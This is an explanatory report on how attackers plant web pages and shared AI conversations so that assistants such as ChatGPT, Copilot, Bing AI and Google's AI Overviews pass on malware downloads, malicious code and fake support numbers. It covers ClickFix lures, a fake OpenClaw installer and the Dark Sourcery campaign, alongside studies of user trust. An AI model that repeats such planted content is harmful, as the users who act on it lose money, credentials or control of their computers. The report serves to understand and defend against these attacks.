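Luo and colleagues later ran 40 new queries on the same assistants and on Google and Bing with safe search on. Both search engines returned malicious links for more queries than any assistant did. The assistants' links were also generally more useful, though Bing's were nearly as good.

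This comparison favours the assistants in two ways. First, the researchers had already reported the malicious links they found to the AI companies, which had begun to deal with the problem. Second, they counted every link on the first page of ordinary search results but only the links in an assistant's main answer. This gave 1,453 links from two search engines and 1,422 from seven assistants, or roughly 18 per results page and five per answer. Each results page therefore had more chances to include a malicious link.

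The difference per link may be much smaller. Before rating usefulness, the researchers removed the malicious links, leaving 1,192 from the search engines and 1,217 from the assistants. If they removed nothing else, about 18% of the search engines' links were malicious, compared with about 14% of the assistants'.

In newer results for Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues also found that AI search did better on popular subjects, but they measured the credibility of the cited websites and did not count malicious links.

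Data voids are different, as another of Luo and colleagues' tests shows. They built a website for a fictional cryptocurrency platform, with technical documentation whose sample code would have sent the user's secret key to the platform. They did no search engine optimization. When they asked Perplexity about the platform using each of eight underlying models, every model repeated the code without a warning and explained where to insert the key. They reported in their conference slides that the attack still worked on a newer model, o3-mini, after the companies had made their assistants safer.

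A search for a well-known exchange can find the real exchange's website, and security companies keep lists of fake ones. The fictional platform had no genuine website to compete with, and a newly published site is unlikely to be on any list. An assistant can therefore do better than Google on questions about well-known exchanges and still fail completely on questions about a fictional one. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often such an attack would work on other assistants, but their test closely resembles the attack on Copilot that Diehl described.

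## Why do people trust an answer that carries a company's name?

A false answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, and Guerra and colleagues did not measure whether people do. The parent asking about Ulvexa and the employee given installation steps for the Quorvane connector know which company's assistant they are using, but not who wrote the pages their answers came from.

People can trust an answer because of the company's name, the web address where it appears, or its form, which is usually one fluent text with links. In everyday use, people usually see all three together. Researchers have tested parts of the form directly, for example by adding and removing links, but there is little evidence on the name's effect, and most of it is indirect.

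### How trust passes between websites

Early research on online trust transfer dealt with a commercial problem. Shoppers had little reason to trust a small business they had never heard of. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, studied how a shopper's first impression of such a business depends on its relationship with an organization they already trust. Trusting an organization here means believing that it is competent, benevolent, honest and predictable.

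One explanation comes from research on how people perceive groups. If two organizations seem to work together or resemble each other, people tend to see them as a group. People form an impression of a group quickly and then interpret new information to fit it, so a good opinion of one member spreads to the others.

In an experiment reported in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (Stewart, 2003), people were more likely to think two organizations were similar and did business together when one's website linked to the other's. Those who thought so trusted the linked site more, and greater trust made them more willing to buy. A picture of a building on a shop's website also made people more willing to buy, which fits the idea that they carry over trust from physical shops.

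Stewart and Zhang also compared kinds of link. Their participants shopped for a laptop using two websites, a computing magazine that people trusted and a vendor they did not know. In a pretest with 114 people, a link labelled as a partner's made the two organizations seem more closely connected than one labelled as an advertiser's, but only by 1.8 points. Having any link instead of none made a difference of 7.6 points on the same measure, so even a link that the vendor might have paid for made the two seem connected.

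A citation in an assistant's answer is also a link from a familiar company to a site the reader may not know. If Copilot cites an attacker's page about the Quorvane connector, the employee may assume that Microsoft has some relationship with the site or has at least checked it. The shopping experiments make this plausible, but they predate AI assistants by two decades. Some users may also understand that software chose the link.

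### Trust in search rankings

People also trust a search result because the search engine ranked it highly. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of college students using Google results pages, some of which the researchers had reordered. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. When the order was worse, they examined the results more carefully but still succeeded less often in their searches.

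Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Some students saw the ten results in Google's order, some with the top two swapped, and some with all ten reversed. Position still influenced where they looked more than relevance did, but relevance now determined what they clicked. Students with the reversed list averaged 38 seconds on each results page, compared with 17 seconds for those with the normal list.

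So few students took part that the change since 2007 may not apply more widely. But the students who found the better result could compare ten results, which someone reading a single written answer cannot do.

### Does the company's name make an answer more believable?

The most direct test of a company name's effect used search engines. In *Brand and its effect on user perception of search engine performance*, Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009) had 32 people judge results from Google, MSN, Yahoo! and a locally developed search engine. The results and their presentation were identical under all four names. In a conference paper on the experiment, Jansen and colleagues reported a 25% difference in average relevance ratings between the highest-rated and lowest-rated engines. They estimated that a positive brand raised a search engine's perceived performance by about 15%.

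Search Engine Land noted that Yahoo scored 15% above the average, while Google, the most famous name, scored only 0.7% above it. The participants may have liked Yahoo, or chance may have played a part, since there were only four search queries. The experiment suggests that a name can change how people judge identical results, but it is weak evidence about which name would help an AI assistant.

No known experiment has shown people identical answers under the names of different AI companies. There is recent survey evidence, though it is weaker. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among those who had heard of Google's Gemini but did not use it, 60% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT was 54%. Fewer people had heard of Anthropic's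 Claude, and 41% of those who had heard of it but did not use it put it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users.

Zou suggests that Gemini and ChatGPT benefit from people's familiarity with Google and OpenAI. This would be trust transfer, because the people who ranked the assistants had not used them recently, though they may have relied on friends or news reports. Zou also discusses trust mostly as confidence that a company will handle personal information responsibly, and someone can trust Google with their data without believing everything Gemini writes.

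In the same survey, 61% of people who ranked both ChatGPT and Copilot placed ChatGPT higher, and 57% of those who ranked both Gemini and Copilot placed Gemini higher. If trust passed straight from a famous company to its assistant, we would expect Microsoft's Copilot to do better.

A health-advice experiment described by PsyPost varied the name of the source. Participants saw a specialized "AI nurse" as no more trustworthy than ChatGPT. Perhaps ChatGPT's familiar name made up for its lack of a medical role, or perhaps neither label made much difference. The experiment changed the role and the name together, so it cannot separate their effects.

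Research on linked websites and search engines makes it reasonable to infer that people believe an assistant's answer partly because of the company's name, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

Employees may trust Copilot because their employer chose it, as well as because Microsoft made it. In Zou's survey, only 28% of Copilot's paying users had bought the plan themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. Most of the other paying Copilot users got it from an employer or school. Zou did not test whether the employer's choice affects trust, and the experiments in this section recruited students or members of the public and did not study employees using a copilot at work.

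### When the web address is genuine

A page on an AI company's own website may gain even more trust than one its assistant links to. People in Stewart's experiment had to infer from a link that two organizations had a relationship, but readers seem not to need that inference when the page's address belongs to OpenAI or Google.

However, a company's website can contain text that the company did not write. A shared conversation, which is a chat that a user has made public, has the AI company's real address, and criminals have used such pages to spread malware. People often learn to spot a fake website by checking its address. These pages pass that check, but it only shows who runs the website. The research on links looked at connections between separate organizations, so it does not show how much trust a genuine address adds.

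### One citation raised trust as much as five

The evidence on the form of an answer is better. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences if they were longer. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five, depending on their group, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

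The website added citations only after each answer was finished. It searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and attached the top result or the top five. For some participants, it instead attached random links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After accounting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.12 points, roughly a third as much as valid ones.

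Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random, but this is less certain than the result for valid citations. In a direct comparison, they found no significant difference between uncited answers and answers whose random citations the participants had checked. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more precise than they are.

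If one citation is enough to make an answer look well supported, an attacker doesn't need many pages. The Ulvexa seller's page is also on the right subject, so it wouldn't look out of place as a random link might. The citation could then make the answer look researched, while the assistant makes the seller's site look reputable.

### What Li and Aral found about links

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, described in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,927 American adults to six groups of about 800. Everyone read answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, and each group saw them presented differently.

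Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. The trust score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table compares five of the groups with the sixth, which saw a plain answer labelled as AI-generated.

| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
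|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| With reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With highlighting for uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With other users' supposed feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| With an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are all small, and the first one's effect on trust is also doubtful. When Li and Aral randomly shuffled the group assignments 500 times, 27% of the shuffles produced a difference in trust at least as large as the one they had observed. The effect of links on trust is less doubtful, because only 3% of shuffles matched or exceeded it.

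Links made less difference here than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, even allowing for the different scales. One possible reason is that Li and Aral chose contentious public issues on which many participants already had opinions, while Ding and colleagues let people ask what they liked. Neither experiment focused on data voids, where readers have much less to compare an answer with.

Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that references increase trust even when invalid. But the other links in each answer still worked, and a participant might have had to click the bad one to discover the problem. The experiment shows that people missed or ignored one bad link among good ones. It did not test answers whose links were all bad.

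Google's original AI Overview on government policies to fight inflation included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The researchers left this mistake in place. Participants who saw the answer with its links trusted it significantly more than those who saw the same text without them, even though one of the linked articles was about deflation.

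### What happens when an answer shows uncertainty

In Li and Aral's uncertainty group, coloured highlighting showed how well web pages supported particular statements. Green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, which is close to what a user in a data void needs to know. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

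Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for those with both colours. This was the largest effect on trust in the experiment, almost four times the effect of adding links. Telling participants that few users had found the information helpful also lowered trust, by 0.21 points compared with telling them that most had.

Li and Aral write that uncertainty highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their experiment cannot fully support this, because no participant saw green highlighting alone. Their figures suggest that orange caused most of the drop in trust. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the average effect of −0.16 and the gap of 0.34 imply an effect of about +0.01 for the version with both colours and about −0.33 for the version with only orange.

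This suggests warnings could help as a defence, since readers seem to respond to a visible sign that support is missing. But Li and Aral measured trust in the answer as a whole, so they did not show that people became better at telling true statements from false ones. People in the uncertainty group also spent about five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain answers. They may have dismissed the answers instead of investigating them, though the highlighted answers had no links to follow.

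### How often do people check the sources?

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. "Checking" meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so participants opened and read a source for at most 9.8% of these answers. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that sceptical readers are more likely to check, but a reader might also become sceptical after seeing an odd web address. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower trust in later answers, so each bad link seems to have lowered trust in one answer at most, not in the chatbot.

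When the answers had links, Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more. But those who saw a bad link in their first answer did not trust the answers significantly less. Links evidently attract some attention, but they don't lead most readers to check the facts.

Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users reported no greater satisfaction. Xu and colleagues also cite research estimating that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

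These figures cover visits to ordinary results and to Wikipedia, so they don't measure how often readers open the links inside a summary. Readers may also not click because they wanted only a simple fact or lost interest, rather than because they trusted the answer. Either way, they lose the chance to notice that the only source is a supplement seller.

Many people also see these summaries without asking for them. In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 5,000 representative queries from real users, and 51.5% returned an AI Overview (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). Users can avoid the overview by adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab, but only if they know about these options.

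### People who say they distrust AI

Surveys seem to show that people don't readily believe assistants. In Zou's survey, for each major assistant, only 35% to 37% of users said they trusted AI in general. MediaPost's *When AI Responses Clash With Brand Claims* reports a survey in which the marketing agency Skyword asked consumers what they would do if a chatbot contradicted a company's claims about itself. 12% said they would trust the chatbot, 29% the company, and 54% said they would look for confirmation elsewhere.

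Skyword's 54% is far above the 9.8% of answers that participants checked in Ding and colleagues' study. People may overestimate how careful they are, but the two figures also come from different situations. Skyword asked about an open disagreement, which gives people a reason to check. In a data void, the assistant's answer and the few pages behind it may all agree, so nothing prompts the reader to look further.

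Doubts about AI in general may also have little effect on how people respond to a particular message. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, some labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, yet the messages were equally persuasive with either label. Some people who distrust AI may also not apply that distrust to Google's summaries because, as Xu and colleagues point out, they may not realize that a machine wrote them.

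The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, people answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure how much people relied on its advice.

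When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-correct assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-correct assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive without feedback, so people could not tell good advice from bad just by talking to the assistant.

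Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, so this does not mean that people prefer AI to a doctor or an engineer.

The conversations also persuaded people more than a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. This suggests that the form of the advice influences people, separately from any company's name. But the assistant's arguments were long and meant to persuade, unlike a short web summary.

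Users in a data void rarely get the kind of feedback that helped these participants. An employee will notice if the installation steps for the Quorvane connector fail, but malicious steps can appear to work. A parent who gives a child Ulvexa may never find out whether it had any effect.

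## How have criminals used AI answers and AI websites to spread malware?

Criminals have used AI assistants to spread malware in two ways. They publish harmful instructions on an AI company's own website and bring people there through a search engine, or they get an assistant to recommend a harmful download. A data void can help only with the second method, because the first doesn't require an assistant to retrieve the page. Most of the well-documented cases use the first method.

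### A question about disk space

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the victim had searched Google for how to clear disk space, opened a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results and followed its instructions. One step was to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer (malware that copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets). Huntress found no phishing email or fake installer, which it had expected to find.

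The conversation was a real page on OpenAI's website. An attacker had created a chat that ended in the malicious command, then made it public with ChatGPT's sharing feature. The chat had numbered steps, neatly formatted code and assurances that the user's personal data was safe. Google's results also included a shared conversation with Grok, xAI's chatbot, that gave the same instructions with a slightly different download address.

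Kaspersky, another security company, found a similar page that was advertised on Google. People who searched for Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, could see a sponsored link to the ChatGPT website at the top of the results. According to Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat*, the link opened a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide for Macs. It too delivered AMOS. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide, then removed the earlier part of the chat. A careful reader might have noticed a line above the guide that identified it as a copy of an anonymous user's conversation.

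Both pages tried to trick people into copying a harmful command and running it on their own computers. Security companies call this technique ClickFix, though Huntress did not at first use the name for its case because it associated ClickFix with fake "prove you're human" checks.

Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded programs, does not inspect commands that a user pastes into Terminal, so the victim saw no warning. The malware then asked for the Mac's password in a prompt that did not look like a real system dialog, and used the password to take full control. In the Huntress case, it could also replace two cryptocurrency wallet apps with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase. The version Kaspersky analyzed added a backdoor for controlling the Mac remotely.

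Huntress confirmed one infection. Its researchers then tried several other wordings of the disk-space question, got similar malicious results and inferred a widespread campaign. Those searches show that other people could have found the conversations, but not how many followed the instructions. Huntress also did not establish why the conversations appeared so high in the search results. It blames manipulation of Google's ranking, but describes the links both as above the ordinary results and as among them.

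Both sets of pages appeared at about the same time and delivered the same malware, so the same people may have been behind them. But neither company names a culprit, and unrelated criminals can use the same infostealer.

### Why the attackers did not need a data void

Mac owners often need to free up disk space, and many reliable guides explain how. These attackers therefore had to appear above good pages, unlike someone filling a data void. They did so by manipulating the ranking or by buying an advertisement, which appears above the ordinary results however reliable those are.

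The victim read a copy of an answer that ChatGPT had given the attacker earlier. The chain of probabilities for a planted page, which an assistant must retrieve and then use, therefore does not apply. A Mac owner who had asked ChatGPT the disk-space question directly would probably have received ordinary advice. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions in the fake Atlas guide, it said they were unsafe.

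The attack relied on trust transfer. Huntress suggests that the victim trusted Google to rank helpful pages highly, trusted ChatGPT's website, and recognized the look of a chat. None of these was a reason to trust the attacker who had made the page. Huntress adds that the steps seemed plausible and that people routinely copy commands from forums and support sites. This is an interpretation of one case, and Huntress did not measure how much each kind of trust contributed.

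### How the method changed in 2026

Security software can extend trust as people do. Trend Micro followed a group that bought Google advertisements aimed at people looking for AI programming tools. Its report, *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, counts 106 malicious hostnames in six waves over seven weeks. The Chinese edition, *台灣佔全球受害流量 30.5%*, reports that the group first used 92 addresses on GitLab Pages, a web-hosting service, and then moved entirely to shared conversations on claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant Claude.

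The move helped the group get past browser warnings, checks on web addresses and Google's Safe Browsing service. A filter that treats claude.ai as safe may also treat a page that a criminal published there as safe. TechRadar's *'This marks a sophisticated evolution'* describes the conversations as fake Apple Support chats that tricked Mac developers into pasting commands that installed MacSync, another infostealer.

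By the end of May, attackers had found a way to do without the command. ChatGPT can display code as a web page, which users can then share. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes how attackers used this feature to put a fake outage notice on the ChatGPT website. The notice blamed heavy traffic and offered a desktop app instead. Its button led to a convincing copy of OpenAI's download page on another website, where the supposed app was malware.

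Maharaj, a researcher at Push Security, found that people had reached the notice after searching for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it. These searches are about as far from a data void as possible. The page had buttons for viewing its code and for remixing it, which a real outage notice would not have. An automated scanner that followed the link to the download site received the website of an unrelated virtual-reality company, so a security team relying on the scanner could have missed the malware.

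Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team issued its own warning, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, which also traces the visitors to Google advertisements. The attackers used a sharing feature as an ordinary customer would. They did not need to break into OpenAI, as eWEEK's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026) points out.

In July, people searching Bing for Claude's desktop app reached a fake download page on claude.ai. The page was a Claude artifact, a document or small program that Claude creates and a user can publish. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* reports that the download installed SectopRAT, a remote access trojan that lets an attacker control the computer. Every public artifact carries a notice that its content is "user-generated and unverified", but a visitor looking for the official app may not read it.

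Criminals also kept using the older method. In August, researchers at Cato Networks reported a fake download of OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, that again reached Mac users through sponsored Google results and installed AMOS.

The newest variant, from September, used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up and publishes. Attackers named theirs "Plus 5.6", according to Huntress research reported in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026). The GPT sent people to a fake security check that persuaded them to run a malicious Windows command. The malware could then access their files, screen, webcam and microphone. A sponsored Google result had brought users to the page, according to *Fałszywy ChatGPT infekował komputery. Nawet prawdziwa domena nie gwarantuje bezpieczeństwa* (Lis, 2026).

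This case is closer to an assistant misleading its own user, because a custom GPT can hold a live conversation. But the attacker had set up this GPT to mislead users, so it could do so without retrieving a planted page from the web.

### How many people did these pages reach?

The published figures count different things, and few of them count infections.

| Case | Known figure | What it counts |
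|---|---|---|
| Disk-space conversations, December 2025 | 1 | Infections that Huntress confirmed |
| Fake Atlas guide, December 2025 | None | |
| Advertisements for AI programming tools, 2026 | Over 2,000 | People whom the advertisements steered to malicious pages before the group moved to claude.ai |
| False outage notice, May 2026 | "Multiple" | Push Security customers whose users encountered the page |
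| Fake Claude download page, July 2026 | At least 29 | Organizations affected |
| "Plus 5.6", September 2026 | None | |

Trend Micro calls the 2,000 people "victims", but some may have opened a malicious page and left without running anything. The figure also covers the period before the group used shared conversations, so it doesn't measure how well those worked. Taiwan accounted for 30.5% of the victim traffic and the Asia-Pacific region for 67.4%, which Trend Micro takes as a sign that the group aimed its advertisements there. Maharaj suspects that the outage notice involved similar targeting, because the advertisements were hard to reproduce.

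TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* reports infections from the fake Claude page at 29 or more organizations on 21 and 22 July. The page had more than 7,100 views by the time Anthropic removed it, according to IT Security Guru (2026). These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate because one person can view a page several times, one organization can have several infected computers, and Huntress sees only the organizations it monitors.

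In the year to the end of June 2026, the response team at Sophos, another security company, tagged 86 cases for AI involvement and on review confirmed 34 as malicious use of AI. The 34 cover every kind of malicious use, so lures on AI websites can account for only some of them. Like Huntress, Sophos sees what happens to its own customers and would miss most infections of home computers.

### What Google and the AI companies did

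Google removed the malicious ChatGPT conversation about disk space from its search results, but Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* notes that the link stayed up for at least half a day after Huntress published its findings.

Google also removed a malicious advertisement aimed at people searching for Claude plugins and suspended the advertiser's account, according to 404 Media's *A top Google search result for Claude plugins was planted by hackers*. The advertiser had passed Google's identity check, which requires legal documents. The check can identify who registered an account, but it does not ensure that the advertisements are safe or that the account's owner placed them. Maharaj notes that criminals also take over other people's advertising accounts.

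Google holds websites responsible for whether their pages appear in unpaid search results. When Claude users' shared chats appeared in its results, Google said publishers "have full control over whether they are indexed", according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. The complaint was about privacy, but publishers could use the same control for malicious chats. If AI companies kept all shared conversations out of search indexes, criminals could not push them up the unpaid rankings. Criminals could still use paid links, as most of the 2026 campaigns did.

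After Trend Micro's report, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, disabled the malicious conversations and promised further measures against abuse. The fake download page in July used artifacts instead of shared conversations, so its appearance does not show that those measures failed. Anthropic removed the page on 22 July, after Huntress reported it. The website that supplied the malware stayed online, and Huntress still saw infections from it in August.

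OpenAI and xAI are not known to have responded publicly to the December conversations. Criminals later published the false outage notice and the "Plus 5.6" page on the ChatGPT website by means other than shared chats. A company that policed only shared chats would have missed both, as well as the Claude artifact.

### Bing's AI recommends a fake installer

In February 2026, a user searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, a free AI assistant that people install on their own computers. Bing's AI suggestion linked directly to malware disguised as an installer on GitHub, the website where programmers publish code. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* traces the infection from that link.

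The installer ran several infostealers and a program called GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. If the criminals then log in with stolen passwords, the bank or email provider sees a connection from the victim's usual location. The page also had instructions for Macs, which installed AMOS.

Of the real cases, this one most resembles Diehl's demonstration, in which Copilot could pass on an attacker's installation steps. A partial data void may have helped. The software appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in late January and was renamed OpenClaw three days later. The fake installer was online from 2 February, so few people had had time to write about the software under its new name. However, the project was already famous and had an official page on GitHub. There may still have been few pages about a Windows installer,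 which is a narrower topic than OpenClaw, much as the imaginary Quorvane connector is narrower than Azure, but Huntress does not report what other pages Bing could have recommended.

Huntress concludes that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI results. This would fit the 56-void experiment, in which planted pages did best on an established site. But the fake project's name also closely matched the search, so one case is not enough to tell the effect of the name from the effect of GitHub's reputation.

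A close look at the project would have raised doubts. Its visible code came mostly from moltworker, a project of the internet company Cloudflare, and had nothing to do with the program offered for download. The Mac instructions downloaded the file from a different account with an odd name. Huntress thinks an experienced person would soon have noticed the Mac command, while a language model could easily treat the page as a real installer.

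Huntress confirmed one victim but thinks the fake installer would very probably have caught others if it had stayed online, because it was Bing's top suggestion. GitHub removed it within eight hours of Huntress's report, but someone created a lookalike on 11 February, a day after the original disappeared. Microsoft, which runs Bing and owns GitHub, has made no known public response. In IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026), a Huntress analyst said that such attackers imitate "whatever the hot tool of the day is". New tools suit them because many people want to install one before they know what its official page looks like.

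### The mining campaign that Microsoft disclosed

On 26 May, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, using their processors to earn digital money for the attacker. Graphics cards do this well, so the criminals imitated programs popular with owners of powerful PCs, including the hardware monitors HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo. Microsoft had linked the campaign to more than 150 malicious websites since March.

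The download contained a working copy of the real program and a malicious file that the program loaded when it started. The file installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-management tool, configured to give the attackers control of the computer. They then used it to install the mining software, which stopped when the owner was using the computer or its graphics card was busy. A victim could therefore have the program they wanted, notice no slowdown and have no reason to doubt the source that recommended it. The attackers could also use the remote access to steal data or deploy ransomware.

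Most of Microsoft's evidence concerns search poisoning, which led people to the fake websites when they searched for the programs. Microsoft has weaker evidence that chatbots also sent people there. In April, it saw reports that chatbots had given users links to the malicious sites. It also found metadata on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and web addresses, that pointed to chatbot conversations as a possible source of visits. Microsoft published one example of a chatbot answer containing links to the campaign's websites.

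The example answer shows that at least one assistant gave out the links. The claim that people followed such links and became infected is inferred from the reports and the metadata. Microsoft says in its summary that chatbot interactions surfaced the malicious sites, but in its detailed account it says only that users "may have been directed" there. It doesn't name a chatbot or say how many victims there were, and it warns that the example does not indicate a systemic problem with any particular AI service.

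Microsoft also does not show that the criminals set out to influence chatbots. Maharaj later summarized the campaign as including "AI chatbot recommendation manipulation", which goes further than the evidence. The criminals had already pushed the fake sites up the search results, so an assistant that searches the web could have picked them up without any extra work by the criminals.

These programs were well known before the campaign, so their names, unlike "Ulvexa", were not data voids. But with more than 150 imitations online, an assistant has many wrong pages to choose from. Checking that a site mentions the right program would not help, since every imitation does. The assistant would need to identify the website of the program's maker.

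### ESET's data on links in ChatGPT answers

These cases show that assistants have recommended malware, but not how often. In September 2026, the New Zealand office of the security company ESET announced that ChatGPT was "routinely" directing users to websites ESET had already classified as unsafe, including fake shops, cryptocurrency scams and imitation login pages (LiveNews.co.nz, *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites*, 2026).

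The data come from 30 days of ESET's worldwide monitoring, not from New Zealand alone. ESET counted three things in ChatGPT's output:

- links to potentially unwanted applications, a category that security companies use for dubious software that may fall short of malware
- web addresses already on ESET's blocklist
- malicious scripts that ChatGPT either produced or referred to

ESET published no totals for any of the three and did not say how many answers it had examined, so nobody can calculate the share of answers with an unsafe link. Even a large count could be a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT writes in a month. ESET also did not report how many people clicked a link or lost anything.

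The categories also leave it unclear what ChatGPT did wrong. An answer might count even if it repeated a suspicious address that the user had pasted in and advised against visiting it, or if it explained a piece of malicious code to a programmer. But the count would miss websites too new for a blocklist, like the fictional cryptocurrency platform that Luo and colleagues built.

In the announcement, ESET reports that phishing made up 35% of the threats it detected in New Zealand in July. That figure covers threats from all sources, such as email, and does not measure phishing through ChatGPT. ESET has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software, and it advises people who use AI agents to run software that monitors AI activity.

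In Podqi's shopping test, 8% of ChatGPT's answers showed a risky shop. The researchers could calculate this rate, which ESET's data lack, because they chose the questions and knew how many answers they had collected. But the test covered fake and dubious shops, not malware. Landymore reports that some questions, such as those about a brand's regional website, produced risky answers more often than others. A rate for malware would probably also depend on what people ask, and no comparable test of software downloads is known.

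## How do false support numbers and login pages get into answers?

A traveller whose flight has changed may ask an assistant for the airline's phone number. Thousands of pages describe the airline, but there can still be a data void for this question if no reliable page gives a working number.

Some companies have no support phone line and may never publish a page that says so. The only pages offering a "helpline" are then the scammers'. Swiggy, an Indian food-delivery company, offers support only by chat. Particle.news' *Google’s AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action* relays a report that a Swiggy customer lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google had displayed.

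In other cases, the old number has stopped working. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes Marcia Hannon, who was changing flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The Swiss International Air Lines number on their tickets did not work, and 47 people were ahead of her in the queue for the airline's website chat. After more than an hour without moving up, she turned to Google.

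A user who asks for a company's support number assumes that one exists. When none does, the right answer is that the company doesn't take calls, but models tend not to reject a question. Most models that Schuster and colleagues tested rarely chose "Can't be answered", even when the information they were given couldn't settle the question. A planted page that lists a number also matches the question better than an official help page that mentions only chat.

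An attacker who impersonates a famous brand doesn't have to get people to ask about it. An airline's customers look for its support number every day, often in a hurry, whereas the Ulvexa seller had to create interest in an unknown name.

Phone numbers are also hard to judge by eye. An odd web address may make a reader hesitate, but a scammer's number looks like any other, and a browser can't block a phone call.

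### Dark Sourcery

In September 2026, Vigilance Security published research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz on a campaign they named Dark Sourcery. Scammers publish many posts, PDF documents, reviews and fake support pages with false contact details for well-known companies. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes present these details as the company's own. The scammers achieve this by planting pages that the assistants find, without breaking into the models.

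Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers' detection system had found attacks on 374 brands. The brands include airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear each day on social media and on government and university websites. Some disguise the phone number with emojis and unusual characters, which get it past filters but leave it readable to a language model.

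Scammers have targeted 374 brands. Neither Globes nor NEWSru.co.il reports how many of these brands an assistant repeated a false support number for, or what share of answers contained one.

Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to change the ticket or deal with the bank. The operator charges far more than the official price or asks for card details. If the ticket change goes through, an overcharged customer may never realize that the call centre was not connected to the airline, so some victims probably don't complain.

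Assistants can still get the false numbers from archived copies after the posts are removed. The Fudan researchers similarly found that Doubao kept citing their articles for days after they deleted them.

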